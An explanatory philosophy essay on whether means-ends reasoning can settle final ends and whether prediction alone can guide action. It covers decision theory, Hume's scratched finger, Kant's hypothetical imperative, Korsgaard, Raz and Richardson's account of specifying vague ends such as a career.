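# Whether means-ends reasoning can settle ends, and whether prediction alone can guide action

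## What ends, means and predictions each contribute to a decision

Practical reasoning is thinking about what to do. Much of it takes an aim for granted and looks for a way to reach it, as when someone who has to travel decides which train to catch. Philosophers call this means-ends reasoning, or instrumental reasoning, and hardly anyone doubts that people can do it well or badly. Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning can also settle what to aim at. The dispute goes back at least to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means, and it took its modern form from David Hume, who called reason the "slave of the passions".

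A related dispute concerns prediction. An accurate forecast helps someone who already wants something, but it is less clear whether an agent with no aims could act on forecasts alone, or whether better forecasting only makes every aim, good or bad, easier to reach.

### Ends and means

An end is what an agent acts to achieve. A means is an action or an intermediate result that helps to bring the end about. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and to spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing about it. Suppose she wants to give up for the sake of her health. Giving up is then both the end for which she stops buying cigarettes and a means to being healthy. If she wants to be healthy only for its own sake, health is a final end.

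Most means work by causing the end, but some are part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts playing one measure of a sonata as a means to playing the sonata. Similarly, when the smoker refuses the cigarette that a friend offers her after dinner, the refusal is part of giving up, not just something that leads to it. Means-ends reasoning therefore includes working out what an end consists of, as well as what would cause it.

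Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to the ends one has, whatever they are. It does not require taking every means, or even the most efficient one. In Way's example, a traveller from London to Paris could fly, but may rationally choose a slower route that passes the homes of friends. Instrumental rationality also does not require acting on every desire. Someone can rationally want both to finish a paper tonight and to see the last showing of a film, but it would be irrational to intend to do both while knowing that there is time for only one.

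Instrumentalism is the thesis that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality, so that no final end is irrational in itself. Many writers call it the Humean view. Much of the interest in it comes from its implications for morality. If acting morally on some occasion would not serve a person's ends, then on this view she can refuse without being irrational.

### Beliefs, desires and expected utility

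Philosophers class forecasting as theoretical reason. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe two ways of distinguishing theoretical from practical reason. On the first, theoretical reason explains what has happened and predicts what will, while practical reason weighs the considerations for and against the actions open to an agent. On the second, which they think is arguably better, theoretical reason concerns what one ought to believe, given the evidence, and practical reason concerns what one ought to do or intend.

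People adjust their beliefs to fit the world, but they try to change the world to fit their intentions. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". A person who believes that it is raining, and then sees a dry street, should drop the belief. A person who intends to go shopping on Wednesday, and notices on Tuesday that she has not yet gone, has no reason to drop the intention, and she goes shopping on Wednesday.

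Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, builds this division into a formula. A decision has a set of available actions, a set of possible states of the world that the agent does not control, and an outcome for each pairing of an action with a state. The agent assigns each state a probability, which measures how likely she takes it to be. She also has a utility function: numbers that represent how strongly she prefers each outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, the standard interpretation is that the probabilities represent her beliefs and the utilities her desires. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an action A as

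EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(O₁) + p(S₂) · u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ) · u(Oₘ),

where p(S₁) is the probability of the first state and u(O₁) is the utility of the outcome that A would have in that state, and so on through all m states. The rule is to choose an action for which this sum is highest.

Suppose the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and someone has to decide whether to cover a field tonight. Covering it is worth 4 to anyone, whatever the weather. To a farmer who needs water for a crop, leaving it open is worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it does not. These two values are reversed for the organiser of a match, who needs dry turf.

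| | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility, rain at 0.7 | Expected utility, rain at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer leaves the field open | 10 | 0 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Farmer covers the field | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Organiser leaves the field open | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Organiser covers the field | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For the farmer, leaving the field open has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than the 4 from covering it, so he leaves it open. For the organiser, leaving it open has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she covers it. They have the same forecast and neither has made a mistake. If the forecast rises to 0.95, they still choose differently, because the farmer prefers the open field by 9.5 to 4 and the organiser prefers the cover by 4 to 0.5.

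The farmer and the organiser agree only when the forecast is uninformative. The farmer leaves the field open whenever the probability of rain is above 0.4, and the organiser whenever it is below 0.6. At 0.5, each expects 5 from an open field and 4 from a covered one, so both leave it open. Once the forecast makes rain clearly more likely or clearly less likely, one leaves the field open and the other covers it. More facts can resolve a disagreement about facts, but here they lead the two to make different decisions.

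On a scale where a watered crop is worth 10 to the farmer and a dry one 0, covering the field is worth 4. This means he is indifferent between covering it and a gamble with a 40% chance of the watered crop and a 60% chance of the dry one, which is why he changes his mind at a probability of 0.4. Multiplying all his utilities by 100 would not change any of his choices. It follows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out, that utilities alone do not allow comparisons between people. The farmer's 10 could stand for saving his livelihood and the organiser's 10 for a pleasant afternoon.

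Some versions of the theory separate the objects of belief and desire less sharply than the field example does. In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 version, agents have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rival theory of 1965 let people both believe and desire the same things, so that someone can judge both how likely rain is and how welcome it would be. But Jeffrey still measured belief and desire separately, so what an agent most wants need not be what she thinks most likely.

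The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The theory imposes some consistency conditions on preferences but does not limit what a person may prefer. Thoma describes it as a theory of taking the appropriate means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be", and concludes that anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves must regard the theory as incomplete.

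### Coherence and reasons

Calling an action rational can mean that it coheres with the agent's attitudes, or that the agent has good reason to do it. Attitudes such as beliefs, preferences and intentions are coherent when they fit together, and a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Kiesewetter and Worsnip give an everyday example of incoherence in *Structural Rationality*. A person intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, but does not intend to get on her bike. An observer can see that something has gone wrong without knowing whether she needs groceries. But judging whether it is sensible to gamble one's life savings on a horse race requires looking at the odds and at what the person stands to lose.

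A false belief can make an act rational even when the person has no reason to do it. The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, imagines believing, wrongly, that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump and only thinks that he has. In Parfit's terms, facts provide reasons, while the rationality of an act depends on the agent's beliefs. In this case, better information would remove the discrepancy, because he would stay in his room once he learned that there was no fire.

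The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses another case, in which more information does not help, to distinguish coherence from reason. A man wants above all else to set off a nuclear war, and intends to do it. He knows which button starts the war, and knows that he will start it if and only if he intends to press that button. His beliefs are true, and his intention to press the button is coherent with both his beliefs and his strongest desire. It is a further question whether he has any reason to press it.

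According to desire-based theories, an agent's desires or aims provide all of his reasons for action. On the simplest version, a person has a reason to do whatever might help to fulfil one of his present desires, and he ought to do whatever would best satisfy his strongest ones taken together. This version implies that the man ought to press the button. Parfit also describes a less simple version, on which a person has a reason to do what he would be motivated to do if he knew the relevant facts and had deliberated about them. This version can avoid that implication if the man's desire depends on a mistake, such as a belief that the war would be over in a day. But if he knows the facts and would want the war as much after the most careful reflection, it too gives him a reason to start it. Defenders could also exclude desires that are objectionable in themselves, but Wallace and Kiesewetter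 observe that this abandons the Humean framework, because it relies on a standard for criticising ends that does not come from the agent's own dispositions.

According to value-based theories, reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. A nuclear war is not worth achieving, and on these theories the man's wanting one does not change that. Parfit, who defends such a theory, allows that desires can matter indirectly, because fulfilling them may bring pleasure and frustrating them may bring distress, but he takes the pleasure or distress to be the reason, not the desire. On this account the man's disappointment might count for something, but it would have to be weighed against the deaths the war would cause.

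Desire-based theories are more plausible than the case of the button suggests. One person loves dancing and another hates it, which seems to be why only the first has a reason to go to the dance. The theories also require no values beyond facts about what people want, which appeals to philosophers who doubt that such values fit a scientific picture of the world. Parfit thinks desire-based theories are popular because the two kinds of theory usually support the same choices, since most of what people want is in some way worth having. But they differ on where reasons come from, and so on whether there can be reasons to have one desire rather than another. Parfit thinks that reasons for having desires are the most important practical reasons, and that a desire-based theory cannot account for them.

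One argument for desire-based theories confuses coherence with having a reason. Its first step is that it is irrational not to take what one believes to be the means to one's ends. Its second is that a person who fails to do this is ignoring a reason. The conclusion is that having an end must create reasons. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss a case, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, that makes this conclusion hard to accept. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver. If the argument is sound, Jo has given herself a strong reason to use a cleaver by deciding on the murder. Darwall rejects the second step. Jo would be incoherent if she kept her intention and her belief but did not intend to use the cleaver, but it does not follow that she has any reason to use it.

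A popular formulation of the requirement forbids the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and failing to intend the means. Jo can comply by picking up the cleaver or by giving up the murder, and the man at the button can comply by giving up the war. This blocks the argument, but if being coherent is different from having reasons, the question remains what reason anyone has to be coherent. Way reports that no satisfying answer has appeared. Blocking the argument also doesn't refute desire-based theories, since other arguments support them.

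### Three questions about reasoning and prediction

Whether reasoning can settle final ends is a question about the utilities in the formula. Even someone who accepts no values beyond what people want can criticise one desire by appeal to others, as when a person's taste for leisure interferes with a career that matters more to them. But instrumentalists deny that we can use reasoning to criticise a final end that fits everything else the person wants. The man at the button tests this claim because his desires are consistent with one another.

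Whether prediction can guide action without ends is a separate question from whether means-ends reasoning can settle ends. In the field example it cannot, because a 0.7 probability of rain favours neither covering the field nor leaving it open until someone's utilities are included in the calculation. This follows from how decision theory describes agents, and does not prove that every agent must work this way. An answer to the question about settling ends would not settle this one either. Parfit believes that there are facts about which ends are worth having and that people can reason about them, but he could still agree that a weather forecast does not contain those facts.

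How much a better prediction helps depends on the aim it serves. Suppose each person could learn for certain whether it will rain before deciding about the field. The farmer would leave the field open on wet days and cover it on dry ones, and his expected utility would rise from 7 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The organiser would do the opposite, and hers would rise from 4 to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8. These gains of 1.2 and 1.8 are on separate scales, so they do not show that she benefits more than he does. A neighbour who just likes the look of the open field might value it at 10 in any weather. He would leave it open whatever he learned, so the perfect forecast would be worth nothing to him, however his utility is scaled.

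The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility, and who revises her probabilities in the standard way, never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides. So by her own estimate, better prediction does not harm her aim, whatever it is, but it helps only where it could change what she does. The result holds whether or not the aim is good, so a wind forecast can help an arsonist decide where to start a fire as well as help a fire brigade decide where to stand.

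## Hume's scratched finger: whether reason applies only to means

David Hume claimed in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason. He argued that we use reason to find out what is true, and that a preference is neither true nor false, so there is nothing in it for reason to correct. He was not recommending the preference.

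Destroying the world would also destroy the finger. Someone who wanted the world destroyed in order to protect his finger would have chosen a means that fails, and Hume would agree that this was a mistake. Hume's claim is about a person who knows what would happen to the finger, has no false beliefs, and still prefers the destruction.

### Hume's argument

Hume's example of the scratched finger comes from *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*. In his account, people use reason to compare ideas, as in mathematics, and to discover from experience what causes what. Neither use of reason moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay a debt, and if he did not care about the debt, the arithmetic would not move him. Knowledge of causes works the same way. When people expect pleasure or pain from something, they feel drawn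 to it or repelled by it, and the feeling spreads to whatever they think would bring it about. If they change their minds about the causes, they act differently. But learning that one thing causes another does not move someone who is indifferent to both.

Hume infers that reason also cannot resist passions, his word for desires, aversions and emotions. He argues that only a contrary impulse could hold back someone who is eager to act. If reason could supply that impulse, reason alone could also move a person to act, which Hume has just denied.

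He then argues that a passion cannot be contrary to reason because it is not a copy of anything. Beliefs are copies, and to be contrary to reason is to be a copy that disagrees with its object, as a false belief does. A passion is an "original existence". When Hume is angry, he writes, his anger no more refers to something beyond itself than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

Hume allows two exceptions, because passions often come with beliefs. A person may fear something that does not exist, or choose a means that will not achieve his end. People call such passions unreasonable, but Hume thinks the fault, strictly speaking, lies in the belief. Someone who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste good stops longing for it once he learns that it does not. Where there is no false belief, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion. Hume applies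 this to the scratched finger, to a man who chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, and to anyone who prefers what he admits is the lesser good for himself.

People often feel that reason is holding them back, which seems to count against Hume. He answers that some passions, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are calm. Like reasoning, they cause little disturbance in the mind, so people mistake them for reason. When a father keeps his temper for the sake of his children, Hume would say that a calm passion has prevailed over a violent one. This explains the experience but is not evidence for Hume's view, because someone who thought that reason itself had restrained the father would expect him to feel much the same.

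The claim that passions refer to nothing is hard to believe. People are usually angry with someone about something, and Hume himself, a few paragraphs later, says that resentment makes him desire another person's punishment. But he can give up the claim and keep most of the argument, because a desire can be about something without being the kind of thing that can be false. A desire for rain involves an idea of rain, but it is not mistaken when the sky is clear, because wanting rain is not believing that it is raining. Desires differ from beliefs in direction of fit, as intentions do.

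The larger gap in Hume's argument is his assumption that reason assesses only truth and falsehood. Without it, a desire could be contrary to reason even though it cannot be false. Plans are a counterexample to the assumption. Something is wrong with intending both to finish a paper and to see a film when there is time for only one, although neither intention is true or false. If that is a failure of reason, then reason has standards other than truth. The preference about the finger might meet those standards, since it could fit everything else the person wants, but the fact that it is not a belief does not show that it does.

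Hume's argument about what moves people is also incomplete, because it considers only judgments about mathematics and causes. He is probably right that neither would move a person who wanted nothing. But philosophers such as Parfit, who believe there are reasons for desires, would add judgments about what is worth wanting. Hume would have to show that these judgments either leave people unmoved or really express a passion, which his argument about mathematics and causes does not do.

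### Whether Hume was an instrumentalist

Philosophers usually call instrumentalism the Humean view, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Hume held it. Most people need to stay alive and solvent to satisfy their strongest desires, so on a desire-based theory, a man who chose total ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness would normally be making a mistake. But Hume says that this choice is not contrary to reason.

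Hume does not accept a requirement to take the means to one's ends either. If a driver who wants to reach Memphis wrongly believes that the road 95N goes there, and intends to stay on it, Hume would call the belief unreasonable but find no fault with the intention. Because he never faults an intention or an action as such, Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard have each read him as a sceptic about practical reason as a whole, who thinks that people reason well or badly only about what to believe. Kieran Setiya has disputed this reading.

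The sceptical view is wrong about instrumental rationality in two kinds of case. In the first, someone acts irrationally without believing anything false. John Broome imagines knowing that his hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. In the second, someone has a false belief but a plan that fits it, like the driver on 95N, or Parfit when he jumps from a hotel that is not on fire. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, adds a woman who puts vermouth and olives in a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka.

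To criticise the man on the windowsill, an instrumentalist therefore needs a rule about means that someone with no false beliefs can still break, and Hume does not provide one.

### Kant's hypothetical imperative

Immanuel Kant distinguished hypothetical from categorical imperatives in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A hypothetical imperative commands an action as a means to something else that the agent wills. One example is "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test," which someone can ignore if the test would serve none of her ends. A categorical imperative commands an action without reference to any further end. For example, a person should help a stranger who is drowning nearby, whether or not helping serves any of her ends. Philippa Foot pointed out that a rule that applies to everyone may not give everyone a reason to obey it. The rules of etiquette,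 for instance, apply even to people who do not care about them.

Kant gave specific hypothetical imperatives for people with particular ends. Mark Schroeder describes Thomas Hill's interpretation, on which a single general imperative underlies them, which is to take the necessary means to your ends, whatever those are. If Hill is right, this imperative applies to every rational agent, whatever that agent wants. That would be awkward for an instrumentalist who thinks that all requirements on action depend on what the agent wants.

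Kant thought the authority of hypothetical imperatives needed no special discussion. Whoever wills an end, he wrote, also wills the indispensable means that are in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on him. He called this analytic, meaning it follows from the concept of willing an end. Willing in this sense is more than wanting. Someone can coherently want a BMW and refuse to take the sort of job that would pay for one. Korsgaard corrects the rule so that it refers to the means a person believes to be necessary. A patient who has never heard of the only drug that would cure her is not irrational for failing to ask for it.

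If the rule were analytic, as Kant claimed, willing an end would include willing the means by definition. Nobody could then will an end and neglect the means, and the man on the windowsill could not really have intended to live. But Kant also held that imperatives are for agents who can either follow them or fail to. He may have meant only that a person who wills the end is irrational if he does not will the means. On that reading the failure is possible, but the rule is no longer true by definition, so someone has to explain why people should follow it.

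### Korsgaard's argument that the rule needs a standard for ends

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) concludes that people can be required to take the means to their ends only if there are also ends they are required to have. If this is right, instrumentalists cannot keep the rule about means without also accepting some standard for ends.

Korsgaard's argument begins from the idea that a person must be able to break a rule of reason even when she isn't mistaken about her situation. If showing someone that a visit to the dentist would serve her ends always made her want to go, Korsgaard argues, "you ought to see a dentist" would only be a prediction of how she would feel if she knew more. It would not recommend anything. *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) illustrates the complaint with the king in *The Little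 Prince* who commands only what would happen anyway. Someone who always takes the means to her ends can still be following a rule, as long as she could have failed to take them.

Suppose a person's end is whatever she pursues. A smoker announces that she is giving up, then buys a packet of cigarettes on her way home. On this definition, she has not neglected the means to giving up, because her end is now to smoke, and buying cigarettes is a good way to achieve it. Every apparent failure to take the means to an end becomes a change of end in the same way. Nobody can then break the rule that we should take the means to our ends, so it is not a rule of reason.

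A person must therefore be able to keep an end while failing to pursue it. Korsgaard explains this by saying that to will an end is to commit oneself to it, or to "give oneself a law". When the smoker buys the packet, she breaks a law she has made for herself. Korsgaard also holds that nobody can make such a law without thinking that the end is good in some way and that there is a reason to pursue it, which brings a standard for ends into the argument.

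An instrumentalist can accept that it must be possible to break the rule and still reject the definition of an end as whatever the agent goes for. Intending to give up smoking has effects besides not smoking. The smoker makes plans, counts the days she has lasted, and feels that she has failed when she lights a cigarette. These facts about her psychology give a clear sense in which she still has the end while she holds the packet, whether or not it is an end she ought to have.

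People can also be clever in pursuing ends they do not endorse, as Wallace (2001) points out in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*. Suppose the smoker now wants a cigarette at midnight but sees nothing good about having one. She works out which shop is open and remembers that it takes only cash. If she then set off without cash, knowing she needed it, she would fail in the same way as someone pursuing an end they endorsed. Korsgaard's account has trouble explaining this failure, because the smoker has not made a law for herself to pursue the cigarette.

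Even if willing an end involved thinking it good, it would not follow that any end is required. The man who wants to start a nuclear war could think the war good and commit himself to it. To rule this out, Korsgaard needs an argument that autonomous agents cannot rationally adopt such an end, and the rule about means does not provide one. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's theory of hypothetical imperatives, rejects her conclusion and argues that instrumental norms would exist even if there were no others.

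Korsgaard explains the rule's authority differently. She argues that a person who always let timidity, idleness or depression divert her from her ends would never really will anything. Each desire would control her in turn, and her will would be no different from the desires acting in her, so she would not exist as an agent. This is plausible about someone who never follows through. But as Niko Kolodny objects, one lapse does not put anyone's agency at risk, so the argument gives the smoker no reason to avoid this particular lapse.

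Instrumentalists face a related but simpler difficulty that does not depend on a theory of willing. If the only truth about practical reasons were that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means, nobody would have a reason to do anything, because nobody would have a reason to pursue any end in the first place. Instrumentalists need to add that people have reason to satisfy their desires. That may be true, but it is a claim about what makes ends worth pursuing, and the obviousness of the rule about means does not support it.

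### Dreier and the tortoise

James Dreier (2001) defends the special status of the rule about means with a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. In Carroll's dialogue, a tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but refuses to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds the premise that if the first two premises are true, then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this and still refuses. Achilles could keep adding premises forever. The tortoise will not apply modus ponens, the rule for inferring Q from P and "if P then Q", and accepting another premise does not make him apply it.

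Lewis Carroll's tortoise accepts an argument's premises but not its conclusion, and a person can fail to act in a similar way. Suppose someone intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary, but will not take it. A friend suggests that he adopt being instrumentally rational as a further end. He agrees but still does not act, because he does not take the means to this end either. So the disposition to take the means to one's ends cannot be just another end.

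Dreier argues that if a person does not care about morality, a friend may still persuade her to keep a promise by pointing to something else she wants. But nobody can persuade the practical tortoise to do anything, because he does not connect what he wants with what would get it. Dreier concludes that a person must accept the rule to be receptive to reasons at all, and that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

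The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the first conclusion is more plausible than the second. A person may need a certain disposition to respond to any reason, but it does not follow that all her reasons come from that disposition. The comparison with belief suggests that they don't. Nobody could reason for long without modus ponens, but a woman who sees rain through the window has a reason to believe that it is raining without inferring it from anything. Similarly, a bystander may have to think about means in order to rescue a drowning stranger, for instance by working out where the rope is, but this leaves open whether his reason to rescue the stranger depends on his wanting to.

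Peter Railton uses the regress against someone who asks why she should be practically rational. He suggests that when she asks whether being rational would serve her ends, she is already relying on the means-ends rule, and that she cannot dismiss the rule as one end among others. But she could reply that she regards instrumental rationality as a capacity and is asking why she should use it, since people can question whether to use a capacity they have.

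### Whether adopting an end creates a reason

The rule about means also seems to require too much. A fellow of a college wants to reform its policies. Any change needs a unanimous vote, an old colleague opposes every change, and the reform can succeed only if someone kills him. Suppose the reformer intends to carry out the reform and knows all this. The simplest version of the rule is:

On the narrow-scope view, if you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, reason requires you to intend that means.

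It follows that reason requires the reformer to intend the murder. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping, because the reformer seems to create a requirement from his intention alone. The case of Jo and her cleaver raised the same problem. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees that a would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason in this way.

Unlike Jo, the reformer has a good end. He presumably had a reason to improve the college before he formed any intention, and reasons for ends are often reasons for the means. Some philosophers still deny that he has any reason to kill his colleague. Others accept that he has one, and say the claim sounds odd only because nobody would mention a reason that other considerations so vastly outweigh. Both sides can agree that he ought to leave the college as it is if reforming it requires murder.

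The usual reply is to forbid only the whole combination of attitudes, as in Jo's case:

On the wide-scope reading, reason requires you to give up the end, give up the belief that the means is necessary, or intend the means.

The reformer can comply by dropping the reform. Kant especially needs this reply, because on the narrow version reason would command the murder by a hypothetical imperative and forbid it by the categorical one. But the wide version applies to every rational agent, whatever she has willed. Schroeder finds this hard to reconcile with Kant's view that hypothetical imperatives, unlike categorical ones, depend on the agent's ends.

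The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes several difficulties. In one, the reformer is so obsessed that he cannot give up the reform, and he cannot change his belief that it requires the murder. He can then comply only by intending the murder. If people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, then he ought to intend it after all. Michael Bratman answers that coherence matters because it is part of governing oneself. A man who cannot revise an end is not governing himself with respect to that end, so he has no such reason to be coherent about it. This avoids the conclusion that the reformer ought to intend the murder, but Bratman has to admit that people sometimes have no reason to be coherent. The answer also works less well if the reformer does not know that he is stuck, because he might deliberate carefully and decide to go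 ahead, which looks very much like self-government. Other philosophers reject the principle that people ought always to take the necessary means to what they ought to do.

Raz raises a different objection, based on his view that people have reason to do whatever would make them conform to the reasons they have. On this view, if the reformer has a reason to do one or another of the three things that the wide-scope rule allows, he has a reason to do each of them, including intending the murder. Broome replies with the example of a hungry man who could end his hunger by eating a sandwich or by killing himself. On Raz's principle, the man has some reason to kill himself. Raz can accept this and add that the reason is hugely outweighed, but a defender of the wide-scope rule could then say the same about the reformer's reason to intend the murder.

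The wide-scope rule also treats the three ways of complying alike, although they do not seem equally rational. If the reformer persuaded himself, against all the evidence, that his colleague might come round, he would comply with the rule by wishful thinking. A defender can answer that the wishful thinker satisfies the rule about means but breaks another rule, about believing what the evidence supports.

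### Doubts about a separate instrumental norm

Raz takes the problem of bootstrapping to show that philosophers have been wrong to trace instrumental reasons to having ends. Under what he calls the facilitative principle, a person who has an undefeated reason to do something also has a reason to follow one of the plans that would make it possible, whether or not doing it is among her ends. His example is Annabel, who cares only about her career and is indifferent to feeding her two-year-old. She has a reason to feed the child, and it would be strange to deny that she also has a reason to buy food. On Raz's account, the reason to buy food comes from whatever makes feeding the child worthwhile, and adopting an end does not give people a special kind of reason.

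Raz still has to explain what is wrong with the man on the windowsill, and with a poisoner who intends to kill but never gets round to buying the poison. He agrees that both are irrational, even though the poisoner's end is bad. On his account, such people are not functioning well as rational agents, just as someone with blurred vision is not seeing well. Good eyesight is useful in general, but seeing clearly need not be valuable on every occasion. Similarly, the poisoner has no reason to be coherent this time, and his incoherence spares his victim. Critics think that a person who notices she has neglected the means to her own end feels some pressure to give up the end or take the means, whereas a description of how well she is functioning would not by itself call for a response.

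If Raz is right, instrumentalists have the order of explanation backwards. They treat reasons for means as simple and uncontroversial, and reasons for ends as doubtful. On his account, people have reasons for means only because something is worth doing. But he assumes this about value and does not try to prove it, so his account would not persuade a Humean who thinks that nothing is worth doing apart from what people want.

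Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, describes a naturalistic project that explains what people ought to do by their desires and the facts about what would satisfy them. Rationalists object that this project depends on at least one command of reason that does not come from desire, the command to take the means to one's ends. Once Humeans accept one such command, they seem to have no principled ground for ruling out others, such as moral ones. Finlay sides with the Humeans and answers that there is no such command.

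He argues that any candidate for the instrumental norm must pass two tests. It must be reasonable to expect rational agents to comply with it, and it must be possible for them to violate it. He finds interpretations that pass each test, but none that passes both. If having an end just means wanting something, people violate the norm all the time, but nobody can reasonably expect everyone who wants a BMW to take a better-paid job. If having an end includes being set on taking the means, the expectation is reasonable, but a person who does not take the means does not have the end, so no one can violate the norm. Korsgaard's idea of commitment is an attempt at a middle position, in which a person is bound to take the means but can still fail to.

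Finlay accepts that nobody can be instrumentally incoherent in the strict sense. He would presumably have to say that the man on the windowsill no longer intends to live, however much he would like to. That is believable of someone who is singing happily. It is harder to believe that a depressed student no longer intends to apply when she spends all evening staring at an application form due at midnight and hates herself for not filling it in. If she does still intend to apply, then a person can violate the norm, and the rationalist can still ask what gives it authority over her.

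## Choosing a career: reasoning that makes a vague end definite

Clare has just finished a chemistry degree and wants a worthwhile working life. The rule about taking the means to one's ends does not help her yet. If she wanted to teach, she could apply for a training course, and if she wanted to do research, she could look for a doctorate. But she has not decided what a worthwhile working life would be, so she cannot tell what would lead to one. She has no false beliefs and has not chosen a means that fails, so on Hume's account reason has nothing to correct.

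Engineers sometimes face the same difficulty. In *Specificationism*, Millgram (2008) describes Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. Passengers would enter a destination and travel there without stopping or changing. A commuter stuck in traffic might want it built at once, but nobody could order parts until the designers had decided what they were building. Philosophers call this specification, which means making a vague end definite by stating what would count as achieving it.

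### Aristotle's doctor

Aristotle seems to deny that Clare can deliberate about her end at all. In W. D. Ross's translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes, "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade, nor a statesman about whether to produce law and order. They take the end for granted and consider how to reach it.

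The doctor takes the goal of healing for granted when he is with a patient, but he may once have deliberated about whether to become a doctor. He may also have to decide what counts as healing when he can prolong a patient's life only by prolonging her pain.

The Greek phrase that Ross translates as "means" is closer to "the things toward the end". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that the phrase covers both things that bring about a settled end, as a cloak keeps someone warm, and what he calls constituents of the end, which themselves count as partly or completely achieving it. On his reading, when Clare works out what a worthwhile working life would consist in, she is deliberating about what is toward her end, and thereby settles what that end is.

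Wiggins supports this reading with Aristotle's remark that choices reveal a person's character better than actions do. Aristotle defines choice as a desire for something in our power that results from deliberation. If people deliberated only about efficient means, their choices would mostly reveal how clever they were. Wiggins thinks choices reveal character because they express a view of what is worth achieving, so a self-indulgent man's choices show where his view is wrong. Wiggins also cites a sentence in which Aristotle connects practical wisdom with true judgment, but this is weaker evidence because the Greek leaves unclear whether the judgment concerns the end or only what leads to it.

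An instrumentalist could accept all of this and say that Wiggins has only widened the word "means", since the smoker's refusal of a cigarette is already a means that is part of her end. But the smoker knows what giving up is, whereas Clare has no settled end to check the options against. Clare changes what she is aiming for when she decides what a worthwhile working life is.

In *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), Aurel Kolnai went further than Wiggins and argued that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. If an end is fixed and nothing else matters, finding the means is a factual question, like finding out from a timetable which train arrives before nine. People have to deliberate when the means would set back their other ends. A doctorate would take Clare away from her father, who is ill. When she asks whether it is a good way into research, she is partly asking how much research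 matters to her compared with being near him. Kolnai is right that people often weigh ends when they seem to be choosing between means. But weighing two ends does not change either of them, and a decision theorist could represent the weighing with utilities that Clare already has.

### Richardson's account of specification

Henry Richardson (1994) argues that people can determine their ends rationally. In a chapter called *Specifying ends*, he admits that people could deliberate about ends without being rational, so showing that they deliberate might be only a verbal victory. He therefore has to explain what specification is and what makes one specification better than another.

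Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* sets out Richardson's definition of specification for norms, which also applies to ends. Whatever satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the wider one. The narrower norm must add something substantive and relevant, such as where, when, how or toward whom a person should act. In Furlan's example from medical ethics, doctors can specify respect for autonomy as following the instructions that competent patients leave for a time when they are no longer competent. Most people accept norms that allow exceptions, so Richardson compares what he calls their absolute counterparts, the same norms without exceptions.

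Suppose Clare wants a worthwhile working life, and narrows this end to a worthwhile working life as a chemistry teacher. She has specified her end, because anyone who achieves the narrower end also achieves the wider one, and the addition is substantive and relevant. Getting a teaching certificate would be a cause of a worthwhile working life rather than a specification of it, because she could get the certificate and never have such a life. Teaching one good lesson would be only part of such a life, so it is not a specification either. Adding that the school must have a green door would not specify her end further, unless Clare has some reason to care about doors.

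Clare cannot tell from the definition whether she has specified her end well. If she aims at a worthwhile life as a teacher, she still has to know what would make a teacher's life worthwhile. If she aims just at a life of teaching, her end is definite, but it specifies the original end only if such a life would be worthwhile, and she needs some other way to judge that.

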